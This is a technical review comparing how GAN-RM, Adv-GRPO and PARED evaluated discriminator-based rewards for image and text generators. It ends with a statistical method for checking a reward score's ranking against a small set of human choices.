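A developer needs to check whether a discriminator's score separates the preferred set from the generator's outputs, whether it ranks outputs for the same prompt as people would, and whether people prefer the generator trained on it. A good result on one check doesn't guarantee a good result on the others. The studies of GAN-RM, Adv-GRPO and PARED mostly measured separation and the quality of the trained generator. None reports how often the discriminator gives the higher score to whichever of two outputs a person prefers, although predicting that preference is the main job of a reward model.

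### Good separation, weak ranking

The AUC measures how well the score separates samples from two sources, whereas best-of-N and GRPO compare outputs from one source. A higher AUC can come with worse ranking of those outputs. In the running example, where 90% of the preferred set and 40% of the generator's outputs are good, the ideal discriminator has an AUC of 0.75 and never ranks a bad output above a good one. If 97.5% of the preferred images and half of the generator's also have a blurred background, independently of quality, the ideal AUC rises to 0.86, but a bad image with the blur now outscores a good image without it. When the generator makes one good and one bad image for a prompt, only the bad one has the blur a quarter of the time, so the discriminator ranks 75% of such pairs correctly, down from 100%.

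PARED's discriminator had AUCs of 0.833 and 0.910, but the response it chose from 16 beat a random one in only 58.2% of comparisons across both audiences (95% interval: 54.4% to 61.9%). If the scores and the judged quality are both normally distributed, this win rate implies a correlation of only about 0.15 between them. At that correlation, the discriminator would agree with the judge about which of two random responses is better about 55% of the time.

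Wiliński and colleagues call the similarity of the 16 responses a plausible explanation, although they had tried to vary them by drawing two with each of eight different instructions. But they don't report how diverse the responses were, and the discriminator may also have learned who wrote a response more than how good it was. A developer could test these explanations by having an independent reward model choose from the same 16 responses. If its choices also barely beat random ones, the responses are probably too similar. If they do much better, the discriminator is at fault.

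The instructions may also explain why selection worked better for children than for adults. Some instructions asked for protective or gentle answers, and the judge was told to prefer conservative answers for children, so the responses probably differed more in ways that mattered for children.

### GAN-RM against a million labels

Images that GAN-RM's discriminator ranked higher also scored higher on ImageReward, HPS and PickScore. But Liu and colleagues show this only in a chart, without a correlation coefficient, so it is unclear how strong the relationship is for individual images. Averages over many prompts can rise steadily even if the discriminator's score orders pairs of images only slightly better than chance. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, taking the top image of ten raised the average ImageReward by 0.112. In a Bradley-Terry model, a gap of that size means people would prefer the chosen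 image about 53% of the time.

These scorers are also an imperfect substitute for people, as PickScore's 65.6% on the HPSv3 test showed. PickScore and HPS both started from CLIP, and GAN-RM's discriminator uses CLIP features, so some of the agreement between GAN-RM and these scorers may come from CLIP.

The paper's main comparison is between GAN-RM and DiffusionDPO, a version of DPO for diffusion models introduced by Bram Wallace and colleagues. GAN-RM used 500 preferred images, while DiffusionDPO learned from about a million labels of human choices in Pick-a-Pic.

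| Generator and training | FID (lower is better) | ImageReward | PickScore | HPS | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, original | 72.06 | −0.040 | 19.460 | 0.277 | 0.698 |
| with DiffusionDPO | 68.15 | 0.180 | 19.869 | 0.281 | 0.709 |
| with GAN-RM and SFT | 64.98 | 0.217 | 19.980 | 0.284 | 0.720 |
| with GAN-RM and DPO | 63.61 | 0.240 | 20.032 | 0.281 | 0.710 |
| SDXL, original | 62.83 | 0.790 | 21.235 | 0.293 | 0.744 |
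| with DiffusionDPO | 63.24 | 1.033 | 21.628 | 0.301 | 0.765 |
| with GAN-RM and SFT | 61.74 | 0.915 | 21.275 | 0.297 | 0.756 |
| with GAN-RM and DPO | 61.95 | 0.893 | 21.305 | 0.296 | 0.753 |

For Stable Diffusion 1.5, GAN-RM matches or beats DiffusionDPO on every measure. The PickScore result is especially impressive because PickScore and DiffusionDPO were both trained on Pick-a-Pic, which might bias the score towards DiffusionDPO.

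However, the row for GAN-RM with DPO shows the generator after three rounds of training. After one round, its ImageReward was 0.099, well below DiffusionDPO's 0.180, and it also scored lower on PickScore, HPS and CLIPScore. DiffusionDPO trained once on a fixed set of pairs. GAN-RM therefore partly replaced the labels with extra computation, which is still worthwhile for a developer who has no labels.

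For SDXL, GAN-RM leads only on FID. Its better ImageReward result improves on the original model by 0.125, about half of DiffusionDPO's 0.243 gain, and its PickScore gain is less than a fifth of DiffusionDPO's.

FID is a weak measure of human preference here because it measures closeness to JourneyDB, the source of GAN-RM's preferred set. The paper's test of how many candidates are needed per prompt reports only FID. Fine-tuning with DPO on the best and worst of two candidates gave an FID of 71.67, compared with 66.20 for the best and worst of ten. More candidates brought the generator closer to JourneyDB's look, but the test doesn't show how much better people would find the images.

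The most direct evidence is a user study in which 14 volunteers, who had no part in the research, compared images from the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 with images from the version trained with GAN-RM and DPO. Across 50 random prompts, they chose the trained version 74.4% of the time. If every volunteer judged every prompt, they made 700 choices, which would give a margin of about 3 percentage points if the choices were independent. But people comparing the same two images will often agree. In the worst case, there are only 50 independent results and the margin is about 12 points, so the true figure could be as low as 62%, which would still be a clear preference.

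The volunteers didn't see images from DiffusionDPO, so the study leaves open the comparison with training on labelled data. They also didn't rate images from SDXL, where the automatic scores were weaker. They judged a generator after three rounds of training, so the result doesn't show how well any one of the three discriminators ranked images.

No people rated the videos. GAN-RM raised VideoCrafter2's score from 80.44 to 81.38 on VBench, a collection of automatic tests of video quality. It improved FVD, a video counterpart of FID, from 1,021.77 to 983.28, but another measure, LPIPS, got slightly worse. VideoDPO, which scores videos with many specialised vision models, reached 81.93 on VBench. GAN-RM therefore achieved nearly two-thirds of VideoDPO's gain with a much simpler reward.

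The safety results also come from automatic measures. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, inappropriate content fell from 42 to 18, but CLIPScore also fell, and FID, measured this time against COCO photographs, rose from 110.06 to 118.39. Liu and colleagues describe image quality and prompt fit as preserved, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. A developer would need people to check whether the model still follows harmless prompts.

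### What people thought of Adv-GRPO

*The Image as Its Own Reward* has the most extensive human evaluation of the three. Twelve expert raters saw two images for the same prompt and chose the better one separately for aesthetics, fit with the prompt, and quality (realism and the absence of defects). The evaluation used 100 prompts for each reward setting.

The two win rates reported together in the abstract come from different versions. The version that starts from PickScore has a 70.0% win rate for quality, and the DINO version, which uses no preference labels, has a 72.4% win rate for aesthetics.

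| Discriminator | Compared with | Share of choices won |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | Original Stable Diffusion 3 | 72.4% on aesthetics |
| DINO | SFT | Over 70% on aesthetics and on quality |
| DINO | Flow-GRPO, rewarding DINO similarity | 75.2% on aesthetics, 66.3% on quality |
| DINO | Flow-GRPO, rewarding a fixed PickScore | 93.5% on quality |
| PickScore, refitted | Flow-GRPO, rewarding a fixed PickScore | 70.0% on quality |
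| PickScore, refitted | Original Stable Diffusion 3 | 72.6% on aesthetics |

The DINO version beat the original model on all three criteria. The PickScore version won on aesthetics but lost on quality, so refitting didn't remove all the flaws of the scorer it started from. The version for images containing text, which has no discriminator, beat the original model on matching the prompt, at 77.6%, but did worse on aesthetics.

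The DINO version raised the average PickScore only from 21.70 to 21.90, yet raters clearly preferred its images. Training against a fixed PickScore raised the average to 22.82, but raters rated those images lower in quality than the original model's. A developer who relied on PickScore would therefore have kept the generator that raters judged worse. This mismatch is also a reason for caution about GAN-RM's results on PickScore and similar scorers.

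The DINO version also improved at tasks with definite answers. The accuracy of text in its images rose from 0.59 to 0.69, and its score on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the requested objects, rose from 0.61 to 0.69. The discriminator doesn't receive the prompt, so these gains probably come from clearer lettering and better-formed objects.

The paper's main text and appendix differ on how many judgements were collected. The main text reports 12,000 over ten comparisons, or 1,200 each. The appendix describes 100 questions with three raters each, or 300 judgements in total. If those 300 covered all ten comparisons, each comparison would have only 30, and the margin of error for the 72.4% result would be about 16 points. The larger count fits the reported percentages better, since no whole number out of 30 or 300 gives 72.4% or 93.5%. Even with the larger count, there were only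 100 prompts per setting, so the margin could be as wide as 9 points. The raters also agreed on criteria beforehand and settled some disagreements afterwards, which makes their judgements less independent.

Neither image study tested whether a preferred set can capture one person's taste, because researchers assembled the sets and other people judged the results. The high win rates suggest that Midjourney's and Qwen-Image's styles appeal to many people, and that the methods can transfer enough of that appeal for another generator to win comparisons. They don't show whether someone who picked 500 unusual favourites would be equally pleased, which only that person could judge.

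### PARED and its automatic judge

PARED's evaluation covers more alternatives, but it used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge instead of people. The table gives win rates against the original version of each model, without ties, for 400 prompts per audience and a preferred set of 4,000 responses. The "average rating" rows are for policies trained on the mean of the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings.

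| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| DPO | 46.9% | 47.1% |
| Average rating | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| SFT, then average rating | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |

With Qwen, plain SFT beat PARED alone, and combining them gave the best result. The lead over DPO after SFT is less certain, because the difference is 3.8 points with a standard error of about 2, and Wiliński and colleagues don't report a direct comparison between the two policies. They warn that win rates against a shared opponent don't establish which of two methods is better.

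With a smaller set of 500 preferred responses, SFT alone reached 57.9%, while PARED reached 64.6% on its own and 65.5% after SFT. A discriminator may therefore be more useful relative to SFT when samples are scarce. But this is one experiment with one model, and the intervals for SFT and PARED overlap slightly.

Gemma 3 27B's rating instructions help to explain why the preferred set worked better than the average rating for Qwen. They cap a refusal at 2 out of 10 for helpfulness, however harmful the request, and give a clear refusal 9 or 10 for harmlessness. A refusal rated 2 and 10 has the same average as a dangerous answer rated 10 and 2, so the average doesn't reward the policy for refusing instead of answering. PARED's discriminator can learn from the demonstrations which combination GPT-5.1 produced more often.

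That advantage didn't carry over to the Gemma policy, where the average rating beat PARED by 14 points after SFT. PARED won 65.9% of the time when the judge compared it directly with SFT, but the improvement was mostly for children. Excluding ties makes the improvements look larger. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rate against the original Gemma model after SFT falls from 61.8% to 58.4% for PARED and from 75.9% to 66.9% for the average rating.

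PARED also moved the original Gemma policy only slightly closer to the demonstrations, reducing the statistical distance between their features by 10%, compared with 69% for Qwen. But a policy can improve without becoming more similar to the preferred set. When training started from the SFT models, the distance grew for both Qwen and Gemma, while their win rates rose.

When the prompts came instead from the UltraFeedback dataset and the preferred responses from DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen reached 71.7% with PARED alone, 66.6% with PARED after SFT and 56.1% with SFT alone. So running SFT before PARED doesn't always help.

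The judge's instructions overlap with those used to create the preferred set. The researchers told GPT-5.1 to refuse if in doubt when writing the demonstrations for children, and told the judge to prefer safer, more conservative answers for children. A high win rate for that audience is good evidence that the policy learned the researchers' rules, but weaker evidence that children or their parents would prefer its answers.

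Automatic judges also disagree with people fairly often. In *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared the verdicts of several language models with human choices. Agreement ranged from 56% to 69% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 38% to 59% for Mistral-7B, depending on the type of question. Agreement fell when the researchers changed an answer's length or tone, or added irrelevant text, without changing its substance. These figures don't apply directly to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is probably a stronger model.

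A judge that makes many mistakes can still be useful. Random errors pull a win rate towards 50%, so they would make PARED's improvements look smaller than they are. A consistent bias towards a certain style or length is more harmful because it doesn't average out over many prompts. But Gemini didn't simply reward length, since the policy whose responses grew longest under a fixed discriminator won far fewer comparisons than the one trained with refitting. Wiliński and colleagues note that their intervals cover only the uncertainty from the limited number of test prompts, not variation from repeating the training or changing the judge.

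### Benchmarks of human choices

*Preference Proxy Evaluations* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark for reward models and automatic judges, built from 16,038 human choices between answers by 20 language models. On its harder prompts, the best reward model agreed with people 66.6% of the time. A rule based only on answer length agreed 59.8% of the time, more often than five of the trained reward models. A discriminator with 60% agreement might therefore have learned little beyond length. Length did not help identify correct answers, though. On a separate set of questions with checkable answers, the rule was right 46% of the time.

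They also tested whether a reward model's agreement with people predicts the quality of a model trained with it. They used nine reward models to train copies of Llama-3.1-8B with DPO and collected 12,190 human votes on the results. Accuracy on individual human choices predicted the outcome better than any other measure they tried, while the ability to rank whole models correctly predicted almost nothing. A reward model's accuracy on its weakest categories of prompt was more informative than its average accuracy, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that training exploits the areas a reward model handles badly.

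The relationship is far from exact, and nine reward models is a small sample. One reward model that agreed with people on 62.4% of the harder prompts produced a model no better than the original, while another that agreed on 59.1% produced a clear improvement. Four of the nine trained models scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. A developer therefore still needs to test the trained generator, even if the score passes a ranking test.

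Human preference data for images has grown quickly. *DyCoRM* (2026) introduced a dataset of human choices between images from a pool of generators. *RubricRM* (2026) tests reward models on 1,000 text-to-image pairs from the benchmark MMRB2 and on GenAI-Bench, where some pairs turned out to have the wrong image or label. The largest collection is in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), which trained a Bradley-Terry model on about 5 million pairs of votes. The votes cover more than 100 image generators and run from April 2025 to June 2026. The researchers removed careless voters and poor prompts before training.

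The papers on GAN-RM, Adv-GRPO and PARED don't report their discriminators' accuracy on any human-preference benchmark. Such a test would be informative, but benchmark pairs often come from different generators. If people prefer one generator's images to another's 65% of the time, a scorer that recognises the better generator can reach 65% accuracy even if it can't rank two images from the same generator. A discriminator learns to recognise sources, so its result on a mixed benchmark could overstate its ability to rank images. The result could also understate that ability, because the discriminator's training covered the outputs of only one generator.

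The tested generators are old or small by current standards. Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022, SDXL from 2023 and Stable Diffusion 3 from 2024, and the language models that PARED trained have 3 and 4 billion parameters. GAN-RM helped SDXL less than it helped the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, as expected when a generator is already closer to the preferred set. Two generators aren't enough to establish a trend, but the 74% win rate may not hold for a current model.

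### Testing the ranking with 200 choices

A developer can check the score's ranking directly against a small set of human choices. For each of 200 new prompts, the generator makes two outputs with the same settings, and a person picks the better one. Neither output should have been used as a negative in training. One pair per prompt is better than several, because outputs for the same prompt tend to share faults.

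If the preferred set represents one person's taste, that person should make the choices. Otherwise, the developer should ask a sample of the intended users. Whoever chooses shouldn't see the discriminator's scores, and the two outputs in each pair should appear in random order. If the discriminator doesn't receive the prompt, it helps to ask separately which output is more attractive and which fits the prompt better. At ten seconds a choice, 200 pairs take just over half an hour.

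The discriminator then scores the same pairs, and the developer counts how often its higher score goes to the output the person chose. With agreement $a$ on $n$ pairs, the 95% interval is approximately

$$a \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

For 60% agreement, this gives the following margins:

| Pairs | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.6 |
| 100 | ±9.6 |
| 200 | ±6.8 |
| 400 | ±4.8 |
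| 1,000 | ±3.0 |

If the discriminator agrees with human preferences on 60% of 200 pairs, its true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 67%. It is probably better than chance, but it may be no better than a simple rule. If scores and quality follow a normal distribution, the highest-scoring of 16 outputs is better than a random one of the other 15 about 66% of the time at 60% agreement, and about 80% of the time at 70% agreement.

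People aren't perfectly consistent, which limits how often the score can agree with their choices. To estimate the limit, the developer can show the person 40 of the pairs again later. Suppose each choice matches the person's settled preference with probability $c$, and all pairs are equally difficult. The person then makes the same choice twice with probability $c^2+(1-c)^2$. If the person makes the same choice on 80% of the repeated pairs, $c$ is about 0.89, so even a perfect scorer would match only about 89% of the choices.

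### Comparing it with simple rules

The same 200 pairs can also test simple rules. For text, the obvious rule is to choose the longer answer. For images, the rules could use brightness, contrast and colour saturation, since *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) warns that generators can exploit all three to raise a reward model's score. Training for the reward model built on 5 million vote pairs varied the same three properties at random, to make its score less sensitive to them. If the discriminator uses ratings from another model, as PARED does, the rules should include the average of those ratings.

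A developer can compare the discriminator with a simple rule more precisely by looking only at the pairs on which the two disagree. Suppose the discriminator gets 120 of 200 pairs right and a rule based on length gets 110. If they disagree on 50 pairs, the discriminator is right on 30 of those and the rule on 20. Two equally good scorers would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five, so this isn't convincing evidence that the discriminator is better, and the developer would need to test more pairs.

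Results for each type of prompt are also worth checking, because Frick and colleagues found that results in the weakest category predicted the outcome well. But 200 pairs split across four categories leave 50 in each, with a margin of error of nearly 14 points, so only a serious weakness will show up.

If the developer uses the choices to pick the best of several discriminators, the winner needs a final test on new pairs. Among ten discriminators that all guess at random, the best will agree with about 55% of 200 choices by luck. Wiliński and colleagues had this problem in one experiment with two policies trained on 500 demonstrations, without length as a feature. They selected versions of the policies using the same judgements they then reported, and they warn that the resulting win rates may be too high.

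### Testing the trained generator

The developer should test the trained generator in a separate blind comparison, using prompts not used in training. Comparing it first with the original generator shows only whether training helped. A harder test is to compare it with a version fine-tuned directly on the preferred set, which shows whether the discriminator improved the results enough to justify the extra work. For this test, people should compare the two models' outputs directly, instead of the developer comparing each model's win rate against the original.

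For a fixed number of judgements, more prompts are usually better than more raters per prompt. If 14 people judge the same 50 pairs, the margin of error on a 74% win rate can be as wide as 12 points. If they instead split 700 pairs, each from a different prompt, the margin is about 3 points. Having several people judge some of the same pairs is still useful for measuring how much their tastes differ. But if the preferred set represents one person's taste, only that person's choices count.
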